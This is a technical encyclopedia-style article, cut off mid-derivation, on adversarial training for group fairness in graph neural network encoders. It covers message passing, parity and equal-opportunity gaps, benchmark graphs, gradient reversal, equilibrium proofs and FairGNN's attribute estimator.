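# Adversarial training for group fairness in the supervised fine-tuning of graph encoders

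## Graph encoders, sensitive attributes and measures of group fairness

Adversarial training for group fairness trains a neural network so that its predictions do not depend on a protected characteristic of the people it classifies, such as age, race or home region. On graphs, the network is a graph encoder, which uses data about people together with the links between them. Predicting credit default is a typical application. A bank holds thirteen columns of data on each of 30,000 card holders, including education, credit history, age and spending, and wants to predict who will miss the next payment. It can also build a graph that links people with similar payment habits and use each person's neighbours to improve the prediction, but it does not want the prediction to depend on whether the customer is over 25.

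*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) introduced this network as a test case. The network links two people if the similarity of their records is at least 70 per cent of the highest similarity in the data. The sensitive attribute, s, is age, and the label, y, is whether the person paid or defaulted. Adversarial training adds a second neural network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict s from the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to prevent this.

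### Message passing

A graph here is a set of nodes (the card holders) and a set of edges (the links between pairs of them). Each node v starts with a feature vector x(v), which is its row in the bank's table. The encoder turns that row into a new vector, the representation h(v), through a process known as message passing. It works in layers, and every layer has the same two steps, which Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write in this general form:

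aₖ(v) = AGGREGATE { hₖ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbour of v }

hₖ(v) = COMBINE ( hₖ₋₁(v), aₖ(v) )

Each layer first merges the neighbours' current vectors into one, then merges the result with the node's own vector. The process starts from h₀(v) = x(v), so after k layers a node's vector includes information from nodes up to k links away.

The best-known encoder of this kind is the graph convolutional network (GCN). It takes a weighted average of the features of a node and its neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix of trainable weights, and applies a simple non-linear function. In the simplest version, the node and each of its d neighbours get the weight 1/(d + 1). For example, if a card holder has no late payments and their two neighbours have three and six, the averaged entry for late payments is (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3, so a customer with a clean record now looks like someone who pays late. This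 averaging is often useful because neighbours tend to behave alike, but it is also where unfairness between groups begins.

For node classification, the task of predicting a label for every node, a classifier then takes h(v) as input and outputs a probability. The usual rule is to predict the positive label when the probability is at least one half. A linear classifier is enough, according to Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*. Because the classifier's only input is h, anything about a person's age that affects the prediction must pass through h, which makes h the natural place to intervene.

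### Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

Labels are usually scarce. Dai and Wang, for example, train on 500 labelled users of a social network with 67,797 nodes. Pre-training makes use of the whole graph by first training the encoder on an objective that needs no task labels. In *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2023) make two copies of the graph, one with everybody's sensitive attribute set to 0 and one with everybody's set to 1. They train the encoder so that a person's vectors from the two copies point the same way, while the vectors of two people paired at random do not. They also train a small decoder network to reconstruct the person's original features from the vector. The resulting vectors summarise people reasonably well, although the encoder has not yet been trained on the task.

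In supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training, researchers put a classifier on top of the pre-trained encoder and adjust the weights of both to reduce the error on known labels. The representation h therefore keeps changing and may lose any fairness it gained in the first stage. If group membership predicts y, the encoder can reduce the label error by encoding group membership. Hu and colleagues give this risk as their reason for adding fairness constraints, including a discriminator, to the second stage. Alternatively, researchers can freeze the encoder and train only what comes after it, which keeps h from changing but also prevents the encoder from adapting to the task.

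### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Dropping the age column from the bank's table leaves information about age in other columns. Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which height and weight imply gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, ranked the columns by their correlation with the sensitive attribute and blanked out the top four. On the credit default graph, this reduced the gap between the two age groups' rates of positive predictions only slightly for a GCN, from 12.86 to 12.00 percentage points.

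On a smaller graph of 1,000 German bank clients, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the same masking cut the gap from 35.17 points to 11.39. So masking can reduce the gap substantially when a few columns carry most of the information about the sensitive attribute. But Wang and colleagues found that some columns barely correlated with gender in the raw table became strongly correlated with it after averaging over neighbours. Choosing the four columns by their correlation after averaging reduced the gap further, to 8.29 points.

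The graph also reintroduces the sensitive attribute, because people link to others like themselves. Dai and Wang counted the links in Pokec-z, a sample of the Slovak social network Pokec whose users come from two regions. Only 39,804 of its 882,765 links (4.5 per cent) join people from different regions. The larger region has 1.84 times as many users as the smaller, so about 46 per cent of links would cross between regions if people made friends without regard to region.

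(One later figure does not fit. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, gives 0.46 as the rate at which links in the full-size Pokec-z graph join people with the same sensitive attribute, and 0.95 as the rate for the same label. The second number is almost exactly Dai and Wang's figure for region, so the two columns may have changed places for this graph.)

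Averaging over neighbours can turn a nearly useless proxy for group membership into a fairly good one when most of a node's neighbours belong to its own group. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other. The groups overlap almost completely, so the feature barely predicts group membership. Now let each node average 20 independent values, its own and those of 19 neighbours, with 19 of the 20 from its own group. The group means move slightly closer, to 0.09 and −0.09, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to about 0.22. The distance between the means therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. If ten of the 20 values came from each group, both means would be zero and the proxy would disappear.

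*FMP* (2022) gives the general condition under which averaging increases the bias, which is (ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1. Here ν₁ − ν₂ is the fraction of the distance between the group averages that remains after averaging, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the factors by which the variance within each group shrinks. In the example above, the left side is 0.9² × 20 = 16.2. The condition holds when links within groups sufficiently outnumber links between them, and it is easier to meet in large, dense graphs.

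Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, looked for the same effect in a trained network. They trained a GCN and an ordinary network of the same size on Pokec-z, both without the sensitive column. They then froze each network's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from its output vectors. With the ordinary network's vectors, the classifier did no better than naming the majority group for everybody. With the GCN's vectors, it was much more accurate for people whose neighbours came mostly from the minority group. Since the GCN never received the attribute as an input, averaging over neighbours must have added that information to the vectors. Their proof covers only random graphs and GCNs without the non-linear function, but the experiment does not depend on it. The point is now common in the field, and *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*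 (2026) calls it a recurring observation.

### The statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap

Work on this problem nearly always measures unfairness between two groups, s = 0 and s = 1, with two numbers. Write ŷ for the predicted label. The statistical parity gap compares how often each group receives the positive prediction:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive:

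ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

Researchers compute both on nodes that they held back from training, usually report them in percentage points, and treat lower as better. Here is an invented set of predictions for twenty card holders, where the positive label means that the person repays:

| Group | People | Truly repay | Of these, predicted to repay | Truly default | Of these, predicted to repay |
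|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 (s = 0) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 or under (s = 1) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The model predicts repayment for 8 of the 10 older customers and 4 of the 10 younger ones, so ΔSP is |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Among the customers who repay, it predicts repayment for 7 of the 8 older ones and 3 of the 5 younger ones, so ΔEO is |0.875 − 0.6| = 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points.

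The two measures can disagree, as in the same example of twenty people. A perfect classifier would predict repayment for exactly the 8 people in one group and the 5 in the other who repay. Its ΔEO would be zero, but its ΔSP would be 30 points because the groups' base rates (the share whose true label is positive) differ by that much. This difference is unfair under statistical parity but not under equal opportunity. Which measure is right depends on whether one trusts the labels, which can't be determined from either formula.

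Low values can also mislead. A model that predicts repayment for everybody scores zero on both measures, as *FairGSE* (2025) notes, and in the example it would still be right about 13 people out of 20. The gaps therefore mean little without an accuracy figure. ΔEO covers only people whose true label is positive, so it does not detect when a model wrongly approves defaulters far more often in one group. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion, covers people with either label. The formulas for both gaps take an absolute value, so neither gives the direction of the gap. Both measures compare groups, while individual fairness, which concerns whether similar individuals get similar treatment, has its own definitions.

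### The benchmark graphs

Six graphs recur in this literature.

| Graph | Nodes | Label to predict | Sensitive attribute | What a link is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | Working field | Region | Friendship |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | Working field | Region | Friendship |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | Salary above the median | US or overseas nationality | Relationship on Twitter |
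| Credit | 30,000 card holders | Default on next payment | Age, split at 25 | Similar payment records |
| Bail (or Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants | Bail or no bail | Race | Similar criminal records and demographics |
| Income | 14,821 people | Income above $50,000 | Race | Similar records |

Dai and Wang assembled the first three datasets. The Pokec data date from 2012, and the two samples cover the Slovak provinces of Žilina and Nitra. Credit, Bail and Income were originally ordinary tables, and their links were computed with a similarity formula, so it is unclear how much the links can add.

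The same dataset name can refer to different graphs. Sasaki lists two versions of Pokec-z, with 67,796 and 7,659 nodes. Only 6,728 users in the larger version have both a known region and a known working field, while all users in the smaller one do. The Credit graph had 1,436,858 links when it first appeared and has 200,526 in the version of Hu and colleagues. The choice of sensitive attribute also varies. *FairGE* (2026) uses each Pokec graph twice, once with region and once with gender as the sensitive attribute, while *FairProp* (2026) uses only gender. Two ΔSP values reported on Pokec-z may therefore be based on different users and different sensitive attributes.

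### Models with and without the graph

The experiment that put the problem on the agenda is Dai and Wang's comparison of 2021. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses each person's features and ignores the links, and a GCN that uses both. They ran every model five times. The averages, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for the gaps, were:

| Graph | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, MLP | ΔSP, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
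|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.3 | 70.2 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | 63.1 | 70.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| NBA | 63.6 | 71.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 17.8 |

On Pokec-z, using the links raised accuracy by about five points and more than doubled ΔSP. Results from a third model suggest that the links themselves are responsible, rather than some quirk of the GCN. For this model, Dai and Wang again used a perceptron, but added to each person's features a vector summarising the person's position in the network. On Pokec-z it fell between the other two models on every measure, with an accuracy of 68.6 and a ΔSP of 6.9. A graph attention network, which weights some neighbours more heavily than others, gave results close to the GCN's. The NBA result is weaker because, with 403 players, the ΔSP figures vary by more than a point between runs (6.0 ± 1.5 against 7.9 ± 1.3), although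 the difference in ΔEO is large.

Later repetitions have found a smaller effect or none. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) measured a ΔSP of 2.76 for the perceptron and 4.76 for the GCN on Pokec-z, a difference in the same direction but about a third of the size. On NBA the order reversed, with 4.00 for the perceptron and 2.03 for the GCN. This may be partly because, among the training epochs with close to the best accuracy, they kept the one with the smallest gaps, which favours any model with some fair epochs to pick from. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) found no penalty for the GCN on Pokec-z. Its ΔSP was 2.33 and the perceptron's was 3.07, but each varied by about three points, so the two are indistinguishable. The amount of bias that a graph adds evidently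 depends on training choices as well as on the data, so Dai and Wang's 9.9 should not be read as a fixed property of Pokec-z.

The graph is not always the main source of the gap either. Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on the three graphs that began as tables. ΔSP rose from 9.91 for the perceptron to 13.40 for the GCN on Credit, and from 2.65 to 7.44 on Bail. On Income it rose only from 24.73 to 25.98, so nearly all of the gap was there without the links. The representation h mixes a person's own features with those of the neighbours, so a method that removes sensitive information from h has to deal with both sources.

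## How an encoder is trained against a discriminator

Adversarial training deals with both sources because it works on h itself. C(h) is the probability that the classifier assigns to a positive label, and D(h) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to s = 1.

### One training step

A step starts with a forward pass, in which the encoder computes h and the other two networks compute C(h) and D(h). Two cross-entropy losses then measure how well the classifier and the discriminator did:

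Lₜ = −average over labelled nodes of [ y log C(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − C(h)) ]

Lₐ = −average over nodes with known s of [ s log D(h) + (1 − s) log(1 − D(h)) ]

The t stands for "task" and the a for "adversary", the name that many papers give the discriminator. Logarithms are natural. Cross-entropy is near zero for a network that gives the truth a probability close to 1, it is 0.693 for one that always answers one half, and it has no upper limit for one that is confidently wrong. The objective combines the two losses:

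min over encoder and classifier, max over discriminator: Lₜ − β Lₐ

The classifier affects only Lₜ, so its training is ordinary supervised learning. The discriminator affects only Lₐ, which has a minus sign, so it maximises the whole expression by minimising Lₐ. This is also ordinary supervised learning. The encoder affects both terms and has to lower the classifier's loss while raising the discriminator's, and β sets the relative weight of these two goals.

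The update rules come from domain adaptation, which trains a model on one kind of data (say, synthetic images) for use on another (photographs). Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, used a discriminator to make the two kinds of image indistinguishable in h. With θ for the encoder's weights, w for the classifier's, u for the discriminator's and μ for the learning rate, their updates are:

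θ ← θ − μ ( ∂Lₜ/∂θ − β ∂Lₐ/∂θ )

w ← w − μ ∂Lₜ/∂w

u ← u − μ ∂Lₐ/∂u

Take one card holder with y = 1 and s = 1, and suppose h is the single number 2. Let C(h) = σ(0.5h) and D(h) = σ(h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.73, and the discriminator gives the true group 0.88. The gradient of Lₜ with respect to h is −0.134 and that of Lₐ is −0.119, so a larger h would reduce both losses. The encoder's gradient is therefore −0.134 + 0.119β. At β = 1 the two parts almost cancel and h barely moves. At β = 2 the total is +0.104, so the step lowers h, which makes this person's group harder to predict but also lowers the probability of the correct label. The classifier's and discriminator's own weights grow in the same step because larger weights would reduce each network's loss.

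In a real encoder, the gradient with respect to h propagates back through the message-passing layers. It updates the weights applied to the neighbours' features and those applied to the node's own. All nodes share these weights, so each step changes every representation a little.

### Alternating updates and gradient reversal

The objective puts the maximisation inside the minimisation, so following it literally means training the discriminator to its optimum after every change to the encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues faced the same problem in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), where a generator network produces artificial images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. They judged that fully training the discriminator at every step would take too much computation and would be likely to overfit on a finite dataset. Instead, they alternated k discriminator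 steps with one generator step, and used k = 1 in their experiments.

Work on fairness adopted the compromise of alternating between discriminator and encoder updates, in varying ratios. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, alternated strictly, using one batch of data for each. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, ran five discriminator updates for every encoder update, which they found necessary to give the encoder a strong enough signal.

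Ganin and Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal, which makes all the updates in a single pass. They insert a layer without trainable weights between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer returns h unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −β on the backward pass. Ordinary gradient descent on Lₜ + Lₐ then produces the three updates above, because the discriminator's weights lie after the layer and receive the normal gradient, while the encoder's weights lie before it and receive the flipped one. In the example, the discriminator's gradient of −0.119 reaches the encoder as +0.119β.

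The shortcut seems to have little effect on performance. In *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), replacing a three-step alternating procedure with the layer left image segmentation performance at the same level. This is only indirect evidence for fairness training, because the experiment used images and its adversarial part consisted of two classifiers that disagree.

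Alternation and reversal also combine. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, do so in their method GAL (Graph Adversarial Networks), whose objective is the one above with λ in place of β. Its core loop, in the notation used so far, is:

```
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    h = encoder(graph)
    task_loss = cross_entropy(classifier(h), y)
    disc_loss = cross_entropy(discriminator(reverse(h)), s)
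    if t is divisible by n:
        update encoder and discriminator from disc_loss, step size β·μ
    else:
        update encoder and classifier from task_loss, step size μ
```

Here `reverse` only flips the sign, and β enters through the step size. Every step updates the encoder on either the task loss or the adversarial loss. Setting n = 2 alternates the two, n = 5 gives four task steps for each adversarial one, and n = 1 would never train the classifier. For n ≥ 2, the discriminator therefore learns on at most half of the steps, whereas Bose and Hamilton train theirs five times as often as the encoder.

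It also matters where the code applies β. In Ganin and Lempitsky's version, β scales only the gradient passed to the encoder, so the discriminator learns at full speed. In GAL and in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), β also scales the discriminator's own update. With plain gradient descent and β = 0.1, the discriminator then learns ten times more slowly. The optimiser Adam removes most of this difference because it rescales gradients to a standard size.

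### The equilibrium

The theory sets the task loss aside and looks at the contest over s alone. Write p₁(h) for the distribution of representations in the group with s = 1 and p₀(h) for the one with s = 0. The discriminator maximises, and the encoder minimises, the value

V = E[ log D(h) | s = 1 ] + E[ log(1 − D(h)) | s = 0 ]

V equals −2Lₐ when the groups are the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues solved this game with real and generated images as the two groups, and Dai and Wang extended their proof to two groups of nodes.

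Hold the encoder fixed and write V as an integral over h of p₁(h) log D(h) + p₀(h) log(1 − D(h)). A discriminator without any limits can choose D(h) separately at every h. The expression a log d + b log(1 − d) has the derivative a/d − b/(1 − d), which is zero at d = a/(a + b), and since the expression is concave this is its maximum. So the best discriminator is

D*(h) = p₁(h) / ( p₁(h) + p₀(h) )

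*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as the Bayes classifier for deciding which of two samples a point came from, so no other rule makes fewer errors when the samples are the same size.

Now put D* back into V. Let m = (p₁ + p₀)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Then D* = p₁/(2m), so log D* = log(p₁/m) − log 2, and similarly for 1 − D*. The two log 2 terms add up to log 4, which gives

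V* = −log 4 + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₀‖m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p₁, p₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) when h follows p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the mean of the two KL terms. It lies between 0 and log 2, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. The encoder can therefore reduce V* to −log 4, about −1.386, but only by making p₁ = p₀, in which case D*(h) is one half everywhere.

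Real groups differ in size, and an average over all nodes gives the larger one more weight. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case. The best discriminator outputs P(s = 1 | h), and its cross-entropy is the conditional entropy H(s | h), the uncertainty about s that remains once h is known. This is at most H(s), with equality only if h and s are independent, so the conclusion is the same as for equal groups, but the values to look for in a training log change. On Pokec-z, where one region has 1.84 times as many users as the other, a discriminator that has learned nothing from h reaches a cross-entropy of 0.649, below the 0.693 expected with equal groups. It is also right 65 per cent of the time by always naming the larger region.

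### Why equal distributions give a ΔSP of zero

If a classifier's only input is h, the rate at which it gives group 1 the positive prediction is the integral over h of P(ŷ = 1 | h) p₁(h), and the rate for group 0 is the same integral with p₀(h). If p₁ = p₀, the integrals are equal and ΔSP is zero, however the classifier works and whichever label it predicts. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states this as a theorem about any downstream algorithm that uses the representation. The theorem does not cover a classifier that also receives the original columns. It also does not cover ΔEO, because two groups can have the same distribution of h overall but different distributions among people who repay. ΔEO calls for class-conditional invariance and a different discriminator.

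An encoder that only partly fools the discriminator still limits the classifier's gap. Edwards and Storkey proved that this gap is at most half of a standard distance between the two groups' representations, provided that the set of discriminators used to measure the distance includes the classifier. When the groups are equal in size and the best discriminator in the set is right with probability a, ΔSP is at most 2a − 1. This is because the classifier's output can be used as a guess about the group, and that guess is right with probability (1 + ΔSP)/2, which cannot exceed a.

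To see how the quantities move together, suppose that h is binary, the groups are equally large, and the classifier predicts the positive label exactly when h = 1.

| P(h = 1) in group 1 | P(h = 1) in group 0 | Best discriminator is right | V* | JSD | ΔSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | −0.650 | 0.368 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | −1.001 | 0.193 | 60 |
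| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | −1.222 | 0.082 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | −1.346 | 0.020 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | −1.386 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, D*(1) = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and D*(0) = 0.2, so V* = 2 × (0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = −1.001. V* changes less towards the bottom of the table. Cutting the gap from 100 points to 80 lowers V* by 0.65, while cutting it from 20 points to zero lowers it by only 0.04. The encoder's reward for removing the last 20 points is therefore about a sixteenth of its reward for removing the first 20, and V* can be close to its minimum while ΔSP is still large.

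### Log-likelihood or cross-entropy

V and Lₐ have opposite signs, and papers use both, often under the same letter. Edwards and Storkey define their discriminator term as the negative of the usual loss and add it to the encoder's objective. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) follows them and warns the reader about the sign. GAL instead subtracts a cross-entropy loss, which defines the same game.

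Dai and Wang use both conventions for L_A in their paper on FairGNN. Equation 11 defines L_A as the log-likelihood V, which the discriminator maximises and the encoder minimises. Equation 17, the full objective, has the same minimisation and maximisation but contains −βL_A, alongside the task loss and two other terms. If L_A were still the log-likelihood there, the discriminator could increase the objective without limit by making its predictions more wrong, and the encoder would be trained to make the groups easier to tell apart. The two equations agree only if L_A is the log-likelihood in equation 11 and the cross-entropy in equation 17.

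| Source | What the discriminator's term measures | Its sign in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Storkey | Log-likelihood | + |
| Ganin and Lempitsky | Cross-entropy | − |
| Bose and Hamilton | Log-likelihood | + |
| Liao and colleagues | Cross-entropy | − |
| Dai and Wang, equation 11 | Log-likelihood | + |
| Dai and Wang, equation 17 | Must be cross-entropy | − |

Gradient reversal creates another opportunity for a sign error because the layer already contains the minus sign. Ganin and Lempitsky correctly add the discriminator's loss after the layer. Ganin and colleagues subtract it in the corresponding formula, though their update rules are correct. Gradient descent on that formula would train the discriminator to be wrong and the encoder to separate the groups. Implementers of these methods can easily check the sign of the discriminator's loss by holding the encoder fixed and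 training the discriminator alone. Its cross-entropy should fall, and if it climbs steadily, the sign is wrong.

### From tables to graphs

Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to fairness, using tables without links. They credit domain adaptation as their inspiration and trace the principle to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Their model has an encoder, a predictor for y, a discriminator and a decoder that reconstructs the original record from h. The decoder is meant for cases where someone else will reuse the representation for another task. They tested the model on census data from 45,222 people, with income as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute, and on about 100,000 hospital records, with readmission as the label and race as the sensitive attribute. In most settings it beat an earlier method that assigns each person to one of a set of clusters chosen to reveal little about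 s.

Bose and Hamilton applied the approach to graphs. Their task was to predict links, such as which films a user would rate highly, while letting each user ask the system to ignore attributes such as gender, age, or both. With K attributes there are 2ᴷ possible requests, and training an encoder for each would be impractical, so they trained one small network per attribute, which they call a filter. Each filter takes a user's vector and returns another of the same size. To handle a request, the system applies the filters for the chosen attributes and averages their outputs.

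Each training iteration uses a random set of attributes to remove, which includes each attribute with probability one half. Each attribute has its own discriminator. The model averages the outputs of the filters for the chosen attributes. If these are age and gender, the average could still reveal gender, because the age filter would not learn to remove gender if trained alone. The discriminators take the average as input, so their gradients reach both filters and train them to remove the attributes jointly.

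To test the result, Bose and Hamilton froze the model and trained a new classifier, called a probe, to recover each attribute. On MovieLens, a set of one million film ratings, the probe's AUC for gender fell from 0.712 to 0.511. AUC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01. They describe this increase as roughly 10 per cent, but it is 17 per cent by these two figures. On Reddit data with ten sensitive attributes, results for requests that had never occurred in training were only 0.025 worse than for the rest.

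Results were worse on a database of general facts. The probe's score fell only from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. The "sensitive" attributes in that test were the types of the entities described, which are closely tied to the facts being predicted.

Liao and colleagues treated the same game as a privacy problem, in which an attacker obtains the representations and tries to infer an attribute. On MovieLens, with β = 0.5 and one of their encoders, the attacker's AUC for gender fell from 0.707 to 0.642 and the rating error rose from 0.852 to 0.881. They lost less accuracy than Bose and Hamilton did, but also removed much less of the information about gender. They also proved a limit on accuracy and proposed a variant that measures the difference between groups by the Wasserstein distance.

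Dai and Wang applied the discriminator to supervised node classification, without filters or link prediction. They train the graph encoder on the task labels and against the discriminator at the same time, and a linear classifier predicts the label from h. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) still uses this set-up, attaching a discriminator with a cross-entropy loss to the final layer. Published values of β are hard to compare across papers. Dai and Wang use 1 with a GCN and 0.1 with a graph attention network, while Bose and Hamilton use 1,000 by default, with a different task loss.

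### Where the proof's assumptions fail

The proof assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity, a game that reaches its equilibrium, and exact averages over an infinite population. None of these assumptions holds in training, and another problem would remain even if they all did.

A discriminator that falls short of D* gives a V below V*, so the encoder minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes this point about generated text and adds that the update may then go in the wrong direction. In the extreme case, a discriminator that always outputs one half gives V = −1.386 for every row of the table above, including the row where h reveals the group completely, so the loss alone can't show whether the encoder is fair or the discriminator is useless.

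Dai and Wang's discriminator is linear, so it can miss a group difference that a linear classifier turns into unequal predictions. Suppose that h is a single number, that everyone in group 1 has h = 0, and that half of group 0 has h = −1 and the other half h = 1. Both groups have the same mean, so the best linear discriminator under cross-entropy ignores h and outputs one half, which gives the encoder no signal to change. Yet a linear classifier that predicts the positive label when h is above 0.5 does so for half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, a ΔSP of 50 points. The example meets Ganin and colleagues' condition that the family of discriminators include the family of classifiers. Their guarantee still does not apply, because it concerns the discriminator with the fewest errors, which training by cross-entropy need not find.

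Convergence is not guaranteed either. Goodfellow and colleagues proved it on the condition that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training adjusts the distribution directly. Training a network instead adjusts its weights, which affect the distribution in a complicated way, and they acknowledged that the guarantee does not cover this case. Liao and colleagues assume that the equilibrium has been reached. In the row with 0.8 and 0.2, for example, if the discriminator is frozen at D(1) = 0.8 and D(0) = 0.2, the encoder minimizes V by giving everyone in group 1 the value h = 0 and everyone in group 0 the value h = 1. This lowers V to −3.22, far below the supposed minimum, but h now reveals the group perfectly, and V jumps to zero as soon as the discriminator catches up. Small steps make such swings less likely but do not rule them out. *Debiasing Graph Representation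 Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) drops the discriminator on the grounds that adversarial methods tend to be unstable or even counterproductive.

The proof finds the minimum of V alone, but the encoder minimises Lₜ − βLₐ, which includes the task loss. At full invariance the fairness penalty is at its minimum, so its slope there is zero, and encoding a tiny amount of sensitive information barely raises it. If that information lowers the task loss at all steeply, the encoder reduces its total loss by encoding it. For a finite β, the solution of the whole game is therefore fully invariant only when no small departure from invariance would help the classifier. Bose and Hamilton's theorem guarantees zero information about s only as β goes to infinity, and they note that an encoder that gives every node the same vector then solves the game too.

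Finally, the averages come from a finite sample. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) describes adversarial training as an empirical version of minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and with few nodes the two can differ greatly. An unlimited discriminator could memorise the group of every training node and score perfectly even if p₁ and p₀ were identical. A restricted one avoids this, but it measures the distance between the groups with an error. Ganin and colleagues quote a bound on how far the measured distance can fall short of the true one:

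4 √( ( d log(2n/d) + log(4/δ) ) / n )

Here n is the number of nodes from each group, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and d measures the discriminator's flexibility, with d = 129 for a linear discriminator on 128-dimensional vectors. With n = 200 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 3.5, but the distance can never exceed 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.1, which corresponds to five percentage points of ΔSP, would take about 2.2 million nodes per group. Bounds of this kind are very pessimistic, and this one also assumes independent samples, whereas neighbouring nodes share much of their input. Still, Dai and Wang start with only 200 users in total whose region is known on Pokec-z.

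## Training the discriminator when few sensitive attributes are known

The discriminator learns by supervised classification, so it needs nodes whose sensitive attribute is known. Known sensitive attributes are often scarcer than task labels. On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang have task labels for 500 users but know the region of only 200.

People often keep their sensitive attributes private. Dai and Wang cite a survey in which only 14 per cent of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) cites studies in which fewer than 30 per cent of users volunteered demographic information. The law also makes such data scarcer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, point to the European Union's data protection regulation, which protects data on racial origin, political opinions and religious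 beliefs.

### The attribute estimator

Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, adds a third network, the attribute estimator, which predicts s for the nodes where it is unknown. The estimator is a GCN with one hidden layer of 128 units. It outputs ŝ, the estimated probability that s = 1, and is trained on the nodes with known s, using the same cross-entropy loss as the discriminator.

The estimator can learn from only 200 users with known s because a user's neighbours in Pokec-z mostly live in the same region. Dai and Wang first train the estimator alone. In every later step, it predicts s for each node where s is unknown, while the 200 known users keep their true values. The discriminator then trains on all 67,797 nodes.

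The guesses are soft, meaning the discriminator is trained on the estimator's probability rather than a yes or no. A user with ŝ = 0.7 adds −[0.7 log D(h) + 0.3 log(1 − D(h))] to the discriminator's loss, which gives one region a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Dai and Wang use soft guesses to stabilise training. They keep the estimator separate from the encoder because a shared network would have to store s in h to guess it.

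After the estimator's first training, FairGNN continues to update it together with the encoder, using a full objective that contains −βLₐ. Taken literally, this term rewards the estimator for guesses that the discriminator cannot predict, whether or not they are correct. An implementation can prevent this by blocking the gradient from Lₐ to the estimator.

*FairGU* (Luo, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reuses the estimator and the adversarial loss almost unchanged in a system that deletes users' data from a trained model on request.

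### From parity on the guess to parity on the true attribute

The equilibrium result holds for whatever labels the discriminator receives. If those labels are guesses, the game's minimum gives h the same distribution among people guessed to be in group 1 and people guessed to be in group 0. That is not yet fairness between the real groups. Dai and Wang's Theorem 4.2 closes the gap under two conditions:

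1. P(ŝ, h | s) = P(ŝ | s) P(h | s). For people with the same true s, the guess and the representation are independent.
2. P(s = 1 | ŝ = 1) ≠ P(s = 1 | ŝ = 0). The guess carries some information about s.

For the proof, write a = P(s = 1 | ŝ = 1) and b = P(s = 1 | ŝ = 0). The people guessed to be in group 1 are a mixture, with a share a from the real group 1 and a share 1 − a from group 0. Condition 1 ensures that the members of each real group in this mixture have the same distribution of h as their group as a whole, so

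p(h | ŝ = 1) = a p₁(h) + (1 − a) p₀(h)

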